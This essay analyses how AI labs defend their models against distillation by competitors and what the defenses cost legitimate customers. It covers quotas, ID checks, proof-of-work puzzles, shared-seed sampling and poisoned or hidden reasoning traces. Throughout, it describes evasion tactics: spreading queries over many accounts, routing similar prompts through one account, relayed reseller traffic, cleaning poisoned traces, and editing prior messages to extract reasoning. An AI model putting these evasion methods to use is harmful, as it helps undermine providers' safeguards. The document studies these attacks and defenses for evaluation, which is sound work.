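A quota limits how much each account can request. The 16 million exchanges came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, which a programmer could reach in an ordinary week. Later campaigns had similarly low averages. The figures in the first row of the next table come from a letter Anthropic sent to US lawmakers, as reported in Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). The rest come from Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026).

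| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

A limit of 100 exchanges per account per day would have interfered only with Alibaba's busiest day, and Alibaba could have kept up the same pace by using 30,000 accounts. The accounts may also have been busier than these averages, because one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to spot.

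Quotas slow down a distiller who can't get many accounts. At 50 exchanges per account per day, a distiller with 24,000 accounts can collect 16 million exchanges in two weeks, while one with 1,000 accounts needs 320 days. Speed matters to distillers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

How well a quota works therefore depends on the price of an account. Suppose an account costs $c$ to set up and delivers $T$ exchanges before it hits a limit or the provider closes it. If the tokens for one exchange cost $p$, the total cost per exchange is

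$$p + \frac{c}{T}$$

If each exchange uses 2,000 tokens from Opus 5, $p$ is 5 cents. When the distiller gets 670 exchanges from each account, an account has to cost about $33 to double the distiller's bill. If the provider closes accounts after 67 exchanges, an account only has to cost $3.30 to do so.

### Identity checks and tiered access

Identity checks are meant to raise $c$. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups in February, because distillers often exploited those routes. Qian reports that in April Anthropic began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to the September report, signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country can trigger the check, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail.

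Account sellers respond by forging documents or paying real people to pass the check. The closest price Qian gives is from a different service, Worldcoin, where iris scans sold for under $30 on the black market. If verification added $30 to the price of a Claude account, 24,000 accounts would cost $720,000 more. That would raise the bill from $800,000 to about $1.5 million, which is still small for a large company.

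Bans have the same weakness. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. CloseAI, a large Chinese reseller, lists bans as an ordinary business expense. So Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious traffic to an organization and act against all of its accounts together.

With *tiered access*, a provider gives new customers less access than established or verified ones. For example, distillers used to get Claude to reveal its reasoning by editing the messages that came before it in a conversation. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts can't make those edits. A stricter version of tiered access withholds the strongest models from the public. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the public. Uren thinks that temporary US export controls on Mythos and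 Fable probably prevented distillation too, but only because they kept nearly everyone from using the models. He expects restrictions short of a ban to have little effect, because the market for access is so lucrative.

Some distillers avoid most of these costs by getting other people to make the queries. According to Anthropic's September report, SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company. A reseller can keep copies of the answers its customers pay for, and if their payments cover its costs, it gets the data for free regardless of the provider's prices.

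The customers also supply the prompts, which adds to what Libon and colleagues call the data budget. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own users' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the exchanges.

### Charging for what a query reveals

Providers usually charge by the length of the text, so a distiller and an honest customer pay the same for answers of the same length. A provider could instead charge more for queries that reveal more about the model. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic et al., 2022) proposes requiring more computing time instead of more money. A caller has to solve a puzzle before getting each batch of answers, and the puzzle gets harder as the account's queries reveal more.

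To estimate how much a query reveals, the provider trains a group of extra classifiers on different parts of its training data and lets them vote on the answer. If nearly all of them agree, the answer reveals little about any particular training example. If the vote is close, it reveals more. When $n_i$ classifiers vote for class $i$ and the provider adds random noise of size $\sigma$ to the counts, the chance that the winning class $i^*$ loses its lead is at most

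$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq i^*} \operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_{i^*} - n_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

The function erfc falls from 1 toward 0 as the lead grows. The MNIST experiment used 250 classifiers and $\sigma = 10$. With these values, a vote of 240 to 10 gives a chance of practically zero, and 130 to 120 gives 24%. A larger chance means a higher cost for the query, which the provider adds to the account's total.

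The provider then sets the puzzle as follows:

1. It predicts how high an ordinary user's total would be after the same number of queries, and calculates the difference $x$ from the account's actual total.
2. It converts $x$ into a solving time that grows as $1.0075^x$, so the time doubles with every 93 units of difference.
3. It sends the caller a string of characters. The caller must find an ending for the string so that a *hash function*, which turns any text into a number that looks random, produces a number beginning with $k$ zeros in binary.

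The only way to find the ending is by trial and error, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average. For $k = 20$ that is about a million, and each additional zero doubles the expected number of attempts. The provider can check the solution with one calculation.

Dziedzic and colleagues compared the total querying time with and without the puzzles. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Who sends the queries | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
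|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1.14× | 1.03× | 1.23× |
| Distiller with unrelated photographs | 289× | 40× | 161× |
| Distiller with generated images | 19× | 4.8× | 9.2× |
| Distiller with suitable photographs | 1.14× | 1.03× | 1.24× |

The last distiller used MixMatch, a training method that learns from both labeled and unlabeled pictures. With 8,000 queries, it made the most accurate copy on each of the three datasets, reaching 91.7% on CIFAR-10, and the puzzles slowed it down no more than they did an honest user. The defense works by recognizing unusual pictures, so like the methods that perturb only suspicious queries, it misses distillers who send ordinary ones.

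Even the large slowdowns are small in absolute terms. A distiller who sent 30,000 unrelated photographs to the CIFAR-10 classifier needed 24 hours instead of 8 minutes and got a copy with 87.8% accuracy. A day of computing time is unlikely to deter anyone who wants the model, and the distiller can spread the puzzles over several machines.

Dziedzic and colleagues also tested distillers who choose their pictures to avoid long delays. Choosing the pictures with the most certain answers usually made the copy worse. But one distiller in the appendix, who knew the provider's estimate for each picture and sent the unrelated pictures that added the least delay, got past the defense on SVHN. Querying took only 1.16 times as long, and the copy reached 88.3% accuracy. The same method failed on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where querying still took hundreds of times as long.

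Opening more accounts helps the distiller here too, because each account starts with a total of zero. Under the formula above, a difference of 930 on one account makes the puzzle about 1,000 times as long. Spreading that difference across ten accounts leaves 93 on each, which makes the puzzles only twice as long. The paper suggests setting the puzzle length for each query separately, so that splitting queries among accounts gains nothing, but leaves this to future work. Its experiments cover only image classifiers with ten classes.

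### Making extra accounts repeat each other

*Lossless anti-distillation sampling* addresses the many-accounts problem. Diao and colleagues leave the model and its probabilities unchanged and control only the random numbers used to pick each token. A computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Normally each request gets a new seed, but under this defense similar requests from different accounts share seeds.

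The provider first divides all possible prompts into groups of similar meaning, called *buckets*. For every request, it then does the following:

1. Find the bucket $i$ that the prompt belongs to.
2. Add 1 to the account's counter for that bucket, $a_i$.
3. Calculate the seed from $i$ and $a_i$ with a secret function, and generate the answer as usual.

Suppose the model begins a certain kind of answer with "First" half of the time, "Let" 30% of the time and "We" 20% of the time. It picks "First" if the random number is below 0.5, "Let" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "We" otherwise. Two accounts each send two requests from the same bucket:

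| Request | Random number | First word |
|---|---|---|
| Account 1, first request | 0.62 | Let |
| Account 1, second request | 0.17 | First |
| Account 2, first request | 0.62 | Let |
| Account 2, second request | 0.17 | First |

The requests from each account all have different seeds, so that account's answers are independent of each other and have the usual probabilities, which is what "lossless" means here. But someone who pools the answers from both accounts has four answers and only two different ones.

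### How much the repetition should matter

The mathematics is easiest for a model that takes no prompt, so that each account's first answer is the same, each second answer is the same, and so on. A distiller with $K$ accounts and $T$ queries on each collects $KT$ answers but only $T$ different ones. Let $L$ be the student's average loss on the collected answers and $E$ its expected loss on new ones. The gap between them measures how badly the student's learning carries over to new data. With ordinary sampling, the following holds for every possible student at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

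$$|L - E| \le 2\mathfrak{R}_{KT} + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2KT}}$$

$B$ is the largest possible loss. $\mathfrak{R}_n$, the *Rademacher complexity*, measures how well the student could fit pure noise if it had $n$ examples, and typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. With the defense, $T$ replaces $KT$ in both terms. The limit on the error then falls with the number of queries per account instead of the total, which makes it $\sqrt{K}$ times as high, or about 7 times as high for 50 accounts.

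With prompts, two accounts repeat each other only when they ask about similar things. If the distiller's prompts fall into $N$ buckets, the limit becomes

$$|L - E| \le 2\mathfrak{R}_{NT} + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2NT}} + 2L_\ell(1+L_G)\,r + \Delta$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Here $r$ is the largest distance between a prompt and the center of its bucket, while $L_G$ and $L_\ell$ measure how quickly the answers and the loss can change. $\Delta$ accounts for chance differences in how often prompts land in each bucket, and shrinks as the total number of queries grows. The first two terms now fall with $NT$, so the theory predicts a benefit when the distiller has far more accounts than buckets.

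These formulas give upper limits on the error, so a higher limit doesn't prove that the actual error is higher. Diao and colleagues cite earlier results showing that limits like the first one are accurate up to a constant factor. For the version with prompts, the experiments are better evidence than the formula.

### The experiments

The first experiment used image generators. A student with 31 million parameters trained on a million images from a teacher with 777 million, collected through 50 simulated accounts. To adjust the strength of the defense, Diao and colleagues mixed shared noise with fresh noise:

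$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\epsilon_{\text{shared}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon_{\text{fresh}}$$

The square roots keep the overall amount of noise the same, so a single account still gets normal images. They also put some requests in a random bucket to imitate a provider that groups prompts imperfectly. The table uses the *Fréchet Inception Distance*, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, so lower is better.

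| Shared noise $\alpha$ | Requests put in the right bucket | Student's distance from real images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no effect) | 8.5 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 21.1 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 29.8 |

An ordinary user's images scored 2.06. With the defense at full strength, the student memorized the repeated images, as its loss on the training data fell to 0.13 while its loss on new images rose to 0.85. At 0.7, the defense did almost nothing. The experiment changed the noise and the bucket accuracy together, so we can't tell from it which of the two has to be so high.

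The second experiment used text. Qwen3.5-397B, the teacher, wrote nine rephrasings of each training question and answered all ten versions. In the defended case, versions in the same bucket shared a seed 70% of the time.

| Benchmark | Student | Before | Ordinary answers | Defended answers | Share of gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
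| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

All five students still learned a good deal. The paper's text reports a stronger effect on GSM8K, but its numbers don't match the accuracies. A useful control would be a student trained on only one version of each question. If it did as well as the students in the defended column, the defense would only have wasted the distiller's extra queries, and a distiller who never repeats a question would lose nothing.

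### Ways around it

The promise that honest users will get independent answers within each account also lets a distiller avoid repeated seeds by sending all similar prompts through the same account. For example, a distiller might have four accounts with 100 queries each and prompts on four topics, each in its own bucket. If every account asks 25 questions on each topic, the 400 answers share 100 seeds, but if each account covers a single topic, all 400 answers have different seeds. The buckets are secret, but a distiller can group prompts by meaning without knowing the exact buckets.

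The same applies to the image experiment, where each bucket held four randomly chosen classes out of 1,000. If a distiller gave each of the 50 accounts its own 20 classes, at most four accounts would share a correctly assigned bucket, instead of all 50. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a distiller could send similar prompts through one account or rewrite them so that they land in different buckets. They think the buckets would be difficult to work out but don't guarantee it, and they tested neither approach.

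A distiller can also use fewer accounts and send more queries from each. Quotas and account-level detection are better suited than shared seeds to stopping this. Shared seeds make it less useful to spread one topic over many accounts, while quotas limit how much of it one account can collect, so the two kinds of defense complement each other.

How well this would have worked against the known campaigns depends on their prompts. In February, Anthropic described variations of a single prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, which is the pattern that shared seeds are meant to counter. Moonshot's relayed requests came from real customers with all sorts of questions, so they would have fallen into many buckets and few answers would have repeated.

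## What do legitimate users lose?

Quotas and identity checks take honest customers' time and money. When a provider hides or alters outputs, customers also lose information, and a benchmark that checks only the final answer doesn't measure that loss.

### Knowing which answers to check

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort 1,000 emails into complaints and other messages, and the API returns a log-probability with each answer. A value of −0.01 means a probability of 0.99, and −0.36 means 0.70. If the model is *calibrated*, answers with a probability of 0.70 are right 70% of the time.

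Say 900 of the answers have a probability of 0.99 and the other 100 have 0.70. The company can expect 9 mistakes among the confident answers and 30 among the doubtful ones. If employees check every answer with a probability below 0.9, they read 100 emails and find about 30 of the 39 mistakes. Without probabilities, the model would still be 96.1% accurate, but employees would have to pick 100 emails at random and would find only about 4 mistakes.

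The company should first test the calibration on emails whose correct labels it knows. A common measure is the *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by their probability:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|a_b - c_b|$$

Group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, with an average probability of $c_b$ and a share $a_b$ that are correct. If only 60 of the 100 doubtful answers were correct and the confident ones were correct as often as expected, the error would be 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01. The probabilities would be slightly wrong but still good enough for choosing which emails to check.

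Without log-probabilities, the company would have to estimate each probability by repeating the same query. Estimating a probability of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.05 takes 84 calls per email.

Altered probabilities can be as bad for users as missing ones. The reverse sigmoid, described earlier, changed a clear cat photo's top probability from 0.99 to 0.60 and an unclear one's from 0.70 to 0.58. A customer who checks every photo that scores below 0.9 would now have to check both instead of only the unclear one, although neither label changed.

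Log-probabilities are less useful when a model reasons before answering. If the trace ends with "36 − 6 = 30", the model will assign the answer 30 a probability close to 1, even if it was wrong to subtract. Customers who need quick classifications without reasoning therefore lose the most.

### Finding out what went wrong

In 2025, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's full reasoning with summaries in AI Studio, its tool for developers. Ji_LingXuan, in *Massive Regression*, called the change a fundamental downgrade and asked Google to explain it, in a forum post that got 107 likes. Other developers in the thread described what they had used the traces for:

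- They could see that the model had misread a request and fix the prompt.
- They could spot failed attempts in a long conversation and delete them before continuing.
- They got franker feedback, because a trace might note that the user was wrong while the answer stayed polite.

One developer in *Massive Regression* added that the traces had helped enormously with tuning agents. Another user reported that misunderstandings now showed up only in the answer, and that correcting them used more tokens than before. These complaints come from people who cared enough to post, and include no measurements of the extra time or cost. But Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, agreed in *Massive Regression* that the value of full traces was clear, and said he could imagine them becoming a critical requirement as models do more of their work while reasoning.

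In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati questions how much the traces explain. He says that most users can't make sense of them, and that DeepSeek-R1 wrote 30 pages about a simple planning problem. He also doubts that a trace reliably shows how the model reached its answer.

This objection matters more for auditing than for debugging. A developer who sees in the trace that the model took "next Friday" to mean tomorrow can change the prompt and check whether the answer improves. If it does, the trace was useful, even if it didn't fully describe what happened inside the model. Someone who has to justify refusing a loan needs the stated reasons to be the real ones, and even a full trace can't guarantee that. A summary adds another source of error. Hartman and colleagues cite research showing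 that summarizing can introduce false statements, and they warn that it can obscure key steps.

Timing also matters for agents, because someone who sees the early warning that O'Shei describes can stop the agent before it does damage. Some editing methods would remove these warnings. TARS, for example, deletes expressions of uncertainty first, and a person supervising the agent would especially want to read those.

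### Paying for hidden text

Customers also pay for reasoning they can't see. A developer in the Gemini thread complained that they could no longer verify the number of tokens on the bill because they had no text to check it against, though they did not accuse Google of overcharging. At $25 per million tokens, a hidden trace of 2,400 tokens costs 6 cents. A 10% overcount would add $6,000 to the cost of a million such answers.

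Measures against extracting a model's reasoning can also disrupt ordinary work. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's API now drops the model's later reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message in the conversation. This stops a distiller from changing the context and asking the model to repeat its reasoning. But developers in the Gemini thread edit conversations to remove mistakes and dead ends. On an API with this rule, the model may then have to work out again what it had already established.

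Screening can also block legitimate requests. Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of them, but an agent may make many requests for one task. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, a task with 50 requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful block.

### Why providers hide reasoning

Kilpatrick thought summaries were better for most users of the Gemini app because very few people read the traces there. He did not mention distillation, which another participant had suggested was the real motive.

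OpenAI says that extracted reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer and help others reproduce a model's capabilities through distillation. In its November report, OpenAI also treats distillation as a safety and national security problem, with cybersecurity as its main example. Kambhampati suggests that OpenAI may have hidden the traces of its early reasoning models because it didn't want people to notice how incoherent the traces were.

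The security argument for hiding traces is strongest when the traces could teach dangerous skills. It is weaker for an agent that sorts invoices, whose developer needs to debug it just as much. VentureBeat suggests a developer mode with full traces. That would help honest developers, but the provider would have to keep out distillers, who have been good at getting accounts.

### What outsiders can check

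Researchers who test a model from outside need many more queries when they see only text. For example, if a model asked to approve a fraudulent payment begins its answer with "approve" once in 1,000 attempts, they need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If the model answers without reasoning and the API returns the top 20 log-probabilities, a single call can show this probability of 0.001.

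Customers can also use log-probabilities to help check which model they are getting, with the signature Finlayson and colleagues proposed. This matters when a reseller might secretly substitute a cheaper model.

Hidden traces also limit research on the defenses. For example, Javaheri and colleagues' test of summaries lacks a comparison with full traces for Gemini. An evaluator using a text-only API also can't directly check whether a summary left out a warning sign. Xu and colleagues argue that this lack of transparency matters because models now solve problems and even make decisions for people.

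### Reasoning that is misleading on purpose

Customers may not know that anything is wrong with a poisoned trace, whereas they at least know that a summary leaves out the full reasoning.

In the blind audit mentioned earlier, Dao and colleagues also counted the valid traces among 50 defended traces from antidistillation sampling and 50 from their own adapter. They considered a trace valid if its steps were correct, its answer followed from them, and it was complete enough to verify.

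| | Antidistillation sampling | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| All important steps correct | 31 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 42 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Complete enough to verify | 45 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Valid on all three counts | 31 of 50 | 36 of 50 |

Some of the invalid traces ended in a correct answer, so a customer who checked only the answer would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. But the audit did not include undefended traces, so it doesn't show how many of the faults came from the defenses.

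Some faults are easy to notice, such as the stray words in traces from antidistillation sampling. Hartman and colleagues show a trace from DOGe, the retrained teacher described earlier, in which the phrase "savings account vertical straight line" appears in the middle of a word problem, where a reader would probably stop. But obvious faults are also easy for a distiller to remove, so designers have a reason to make faults subtle, and subtle faults are harder for customers to notice.

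*Protecting the Trace* proposes TraceGuard, which poisons the sentences most important to the teacher's reasoning, and presents this as a way to share a model's insights safely. But customers most need to trust those same sentences, and poisoning them may not prevent distillation. VentureBeat reports experiments in which models trained on false reasoning with correct results learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully selected traces. If this holds more widely, a provider could mislead people who read the traces and gain little protection.

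### Who bears the harm

These defenses most obviously harm paying customers who read the trace, but they can also harm customers who have permission to train on the answers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that OpenAI and others offer distillation tools to business customers. The Frontier Model Forum says a developer may authorize distillation, for example to adapt a model to the life sciences. A provider that poisons every answer would damage these customers' models, so it would have to turn the defense off for them.

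Other cases are less clear. *The distillation panic*, written for Interconnects by a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, says that the institute's Olmo models are distilled from a mix of open and closed models, and that using closed APIs this way has always been a gray area. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged the Chinese campaigns a breach of their terms because the aim was to train directly competing models. The US government doesn't object to distillation as such. LawAI quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as calling its legitimate use a "vital part" of creating open models. A filter based only on query patterns may be unable to distinguish a university group from a competitor.

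Poisoning outputs only for accounts that look suspicious would spare most customers, but not all. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to distillation also carried ordinary requests from unrelated customers or from Moonshot's own users. Poisoning the outputs to those accounts would have given misleading explanations to people uninvolved in the distillation, many of whom may not have known which company's model they were using.

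Poisoned text can also spread beyond the API. A customer may paste an explanation into a forum answer or course notes, where readers can't tell that it came from a defended model. Another developer may later collect that text as training data without ever querying the provider. Studies of these defenses don't measure this harm, because they test only the teacher and a student trained directly on its answers.

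### Could poisoning allow more openness?

The best argument for poisoning reasoning traces is that the realistic alternative, hiding them, is worse for users. Savani and colleagues observe that distillation gives providers a reason to hide reasoning from everyone. Xu and colleagues, who include Savani and Trockman, add that hiding is bad for users and that distillers can defeat it anyway. If a provider could publish traces that people can read but student models can't learn from, it would have less reason to hide them.

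Whether this works depends on how readable the traces are at the strength needed to stop a student. Dao and colleagues measured both on GSM8K, with a language model grading fluency from 1 to 100. These are averages over three runs for antidistillation sampling and a student that scored 43.5% undistilled:

| Setting | Teacher | Student | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 89.4% | 57.5% | 97 |
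| Mildest | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96 |
| Second | 84.5% | 56.3% | 88 |
| Third | 79.1% | 50.8% | 65 |
| Strongest | 66.3% | 40.4% | 37 |

At the mildest setting, the text was almost as fluent as usual, but the student learned at least as much as it did from ordinary traces. Only the strongest setting made the student perform worse than it did without distillation, and at that setting the traces were hard to read and the teacher lost 23 points of accuracy. With the adapter, the text was more fluent, with a fluency score of 79 when the student scored 39.2%, but the teacher's accuracy still fell to 68.2%.

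These figures come from the developers of a competing method. Allouah and colleagues found a much larger effect on a passive student while the teacher was still at 82%, so the trade-off may be less severe than it appears from the table. But most of that protection disappeared when the distiller gave more weight to useful traces. If a provider published its model's reasoning because it trusted the poisoning, an adaptive distiller would get text that the provider would otherwise have kept private.

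The case for openness is stronger when edits keep the content. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, people clearly preferred reordered traces without self-talk over summaries, and such traces need not contain false statements. A provider could also tell its customers that it edits the reasoning. Secrecy adds little protection against a distiller who cleans up the text, since the cleanup script used by Libon and colleagues works without knowledge of the defense.

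## Can useful outputs be made hard to learn from at all?

Most of the defenses so far either made customers' answers worse or lost much of their effect when the distiller adapted. A short argument suggests that this is unavoidable:

1. Customers must be able to get correct, usable answers.
2. A distiller can do whatever a customer can do.
3. Correct, usable answers are training data for the ability that produced them.
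4. Therefore, a distiller can train a student that has this ability.

Providers can weaken the first two premises by refusing some requests and limiting how much each account can ask. The third premise is the weakest, because although a student can usually learn something from correct answers, copying is worthwhile only if the student learns enough at a low enough cost. An attack that takes a trillion queries would satisfy the conclusion but pose no practical threat.

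### What learning theory proves

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri et al., 2018) points out that copying a model through its API is a form of *active learning*, in which a learner picks inputs and asks for their labels. Any active learning method that generates its own inputs therefore works as an attack, with the same number of queries.

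They tested this on linear models that answer yes or no. For a model with 64 inputs, 900 labels were enough to recover the direction of its weights with an error of at most 0.0001. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, the 900 queries cost nine cents.

Now suppose the provider gives wrong answers at random, each with a probability of at most $\rho$, which is below one half. The distiller can ask every question several times and keep the most common answer. If each answer is right 90% of the time, the majority of five is right 99% of the time. The paper proves that if an attack on the undefended model takes $q$ queries and fails with probability $\delta$, then this many queries are enough against the defended one, with a failure probability of at most $2\delta$:

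$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\; q \ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

The fraction grows as the answers get closer to random. The formula includes a logarithm because all $q$ majority votes must be correct. With $q = 900$, $\rho = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it gives about 2 million queries, or $205. A method designed for noisy labels needed only 36,546 queries, or $3.65. Few customers would pay for a yes-or-no service that is wrong 40% of the time.

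Voting works only if the errors differ each time. A provider could return the same wrong answer whenever someone repeats the question, but then an honest customer who asks again can't get the right answer either.

The provider can also concentrate the errors near the decision boundary, where efficient attacks send most of their queries. One such defense picks a slightly different model for every query. These models agree on most inputs, but their answers are almost random close to the boundary. The efficient attacks failed against this defense, but a cruder one succeeded. It queries random inputs and sums them, adding an input if the answer is yes and subtracting it if the answer is no. The errors mostly cancel out, and the sum points in the direction of the model's weights. Reaching an error of about 0.1 took up to 10,000 queries, which would cost $1, and reaching 0.001 took about 10 million,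 which would cost $1,000. So the defense made a precise copy thousands of times more expensive but didn't prevent it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider errors that depend on the input the most promising kind of defense, but they suspect that preventing extraction may require giving up some accuracy.

The theorem is narrower than the claim that "model extraction is inevitable", for which Sanyal and colleagues cite this work. It shows that if a model is already easy to copy, random errors do little to protect it. It doesn't show that large neural networks are easy to copy, and the paper leaves those networks to future work. For models built from decision trees, *From Counterfactuals to Trees* gives methods that provably make a perfect copy and bounds the number of queries they need.

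The practical attacks may also require more resources than they appear to. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that their reported success comes mostly from data the attacker already had, and recommends testing attackers who start with little or no data.

### Functions that are useful but impossible to learn

Alan Turing once described a small program on a Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1986) showed how to build functions with this property, now called *pseudorandom functions*.

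The construction needs a secret key of $k$ bits and a generator that stretches $k$ bits into $2k$ bits that look random. To compute the function for the input 101, the owner does the following:

1. Apply the generator to the key and keep the right half of the output, because the first digit is 1.
2. Apply the generator to that half and keep the left half, because the second digit is 0.
3. Apply it again and keep the right half, which is the answer.

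An input of 128 digits takes 128 steps, although there are $2^{128}$ possible inputs.

An outsider may query the function on as many inputs as they have time for, choosing each after seeing the earlier answers. They then name a new input and receive two numbers, the true value and a random one. Goldreich and colleagues proved that no efficient method can tell them apart noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

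The outsider does not lack information. As Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, explain, the number of examples that is enough in principle grows only in proportion to the length of the key. A wrong key that gives wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs will match $m$ random examples with a probability of at most $0.99^m$. There are $2^n$ possible keys of $n$ bits, so the examples rule out all such keys with 99% probability once

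$$2^n \times 0.99^m \le 0.01$$

For a 128-bit key, this takes about 9,300 examples. But trying all the keys would take about 10 trillion years, even at a billion billion keys per second.

Bogdanov and Rosen also give a short proof that no efficient learning method can predict the function's value on a new input. If one could, someone could train it on examples from an unknown source and check its prediction for an input it hasn't seen. The prediction would usually be right if the source was the pseudorandom function, but right only by chance if the source was truly random. This would distinguish the two sources, which contradicts the theorem.

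A bank can use one of these functions to compute a tag for each message, and a branch with the same key can recompute the tag to check that the message is genuine. Someone without the key who has seen a million tags still can't forge one for a new message. So the third premise is false as a general rule, because a service can give correct and useful answers from which no one can learn to produce more.

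### Why this does not protect a language model

A language model's answers are useful because they follow patterns that a reader can understand, unlike a tag, which is useful because nobody can predict it. A customer who reads a solution to one problem can often solve a similar one, and a student model learns from the same patterns. A provider could scramble the answers with a pseudorandom function, but customers would need the key to read them, and a distiller could get the key by signing up as a customer. Diao and colleagues' shared seeds use a secret function, but it controls which accounts receive repeated answers and leaves the text readable.

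The teacher learned these abilities from text and practice, which is also direct evidence that they are learnable. There is no such evidence for a pseudorandom function, because its owner picks a random key instead of training it. The open question for a language model is how much the teacher's answers reduce the training needed.

The worst-case formula gives little guidance here. For a teacher with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, it requires nearly 8 trillion examples, but Ding and colleagues' student models improved a lot with 17,000 traces. They needed so few because they could already use language and do some mathematics, and only had to learn a particular way of using those skills.

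Some answers are useful to people but worthless as training data. Suppose a customer sends a model the product of two large primes, and the model returns the primes. The answer is hard to find, but the customer can check it with one multiplication. It doesn't show how the model found it, and a million such answers would not help a distiller, because anyone can make the same kind of example by multiplying two primes. If such examples were enough to learn factoring, factoring would already be easy. Few requests to a language model are this extreme, but some come closer than others.

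Cryptography can also help the distiller. For models as simple as decision trees, no efficient detector that looks only at an account's queries can let every honest customer through and stop every distiller. This result rests on the standard assumption that it is hard to recover a secret from sums that are sometimes wrong. A detector that did work would force distillers to ask the same kinds of questions as honest customers, which would protect the model as long as nobody could learn it from those. The attack avoids detection by hiding its real questions inside queries that look random to anyone who doesn't know the distiller's secret.

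This theorem covers neural networks only to the extent that they behave like small decision trees, and it concerns a very sophisticated distiller. In real campaigns, distillers have hidden their queries more simply, by mixing them with ordinary customers' requests.

### Where providers have room

The most direct option is to refuse. If a model never helps with a task, the first premise fails and the distiller gets no examples of it. This suits narrow, dangerous abilities, although honest security researchers lose access too, but not the mathematics and programming that most customers pay for. A student can also pick up a skill from neighboring tasks, as Hinton and colleagues' student did with handwritten 3s, so a provider that refuses only the most dangerous requests may still teach many of the skills behind them.

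The output of a long agent task can be useful but hard to learn from, because the result can reveal little about the process. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens while reading a program and testing theories, most of which it abandons, and then changes ten lines of code. A distiller who sees only those ten lines gets a correct answer, as in the factoring example, but not the search behind it. OpenAI's finding that exact traces taught more than summaries on cybersecurity tasks is consistent with this.

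But the provider only benefits if it hides the agent's actions as well as its reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues' student models made large gains from visible actions and short summaries. An agent that works on the customer's own computer can't hide its commands, and customers have good reasons to want to see them. This protection is therefore best suited to work that runs on the provider's servers and ends in a result the customer can test.

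Defenses can also give providers some protection on tasks without an automatic check, such as legal advice or research plans. A distiller can't easily tell which answers to these tasks a defense has spoiled, so even the matched-utility budget that Libon and colleagues propose is of little use to them.

But honest customers can't recognize the spoiled answers either. A provider that quietly lowers the quality of legal advice to hinder distillers would do the most harm to customers who rely on that advice. Because customers can't check for this, it is more attractive to limit the number of answers or require more money or computation for each one. The puzzles that Dziedzic and colleagues propose, for example, leave every answer intact.

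### Where distillers have room

On tasks that a computer can check, a distiller needs much less than a full explanation. A hint may be enough for the student to solve a problem occasionally, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes, as Javaheri and colleagues found with poisoned traces and summaries. The student then trains on its own solutions, so most oddities in the teacher's style no longer matter.

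Even an API that returns only final answers can supply the reward signal for this training. Suppose a distiller has 10,000 new mathematics problems but no answer key. The teacher's final answers can serve as the key, and the student gets a reward whenever its own solution ends with the same answer. The provider can't corrupt the key without giving customers wrong answers. The student must sometimes reach the right answer to learn from these rewards, so the method works poorly for problems far beyond its current ability.

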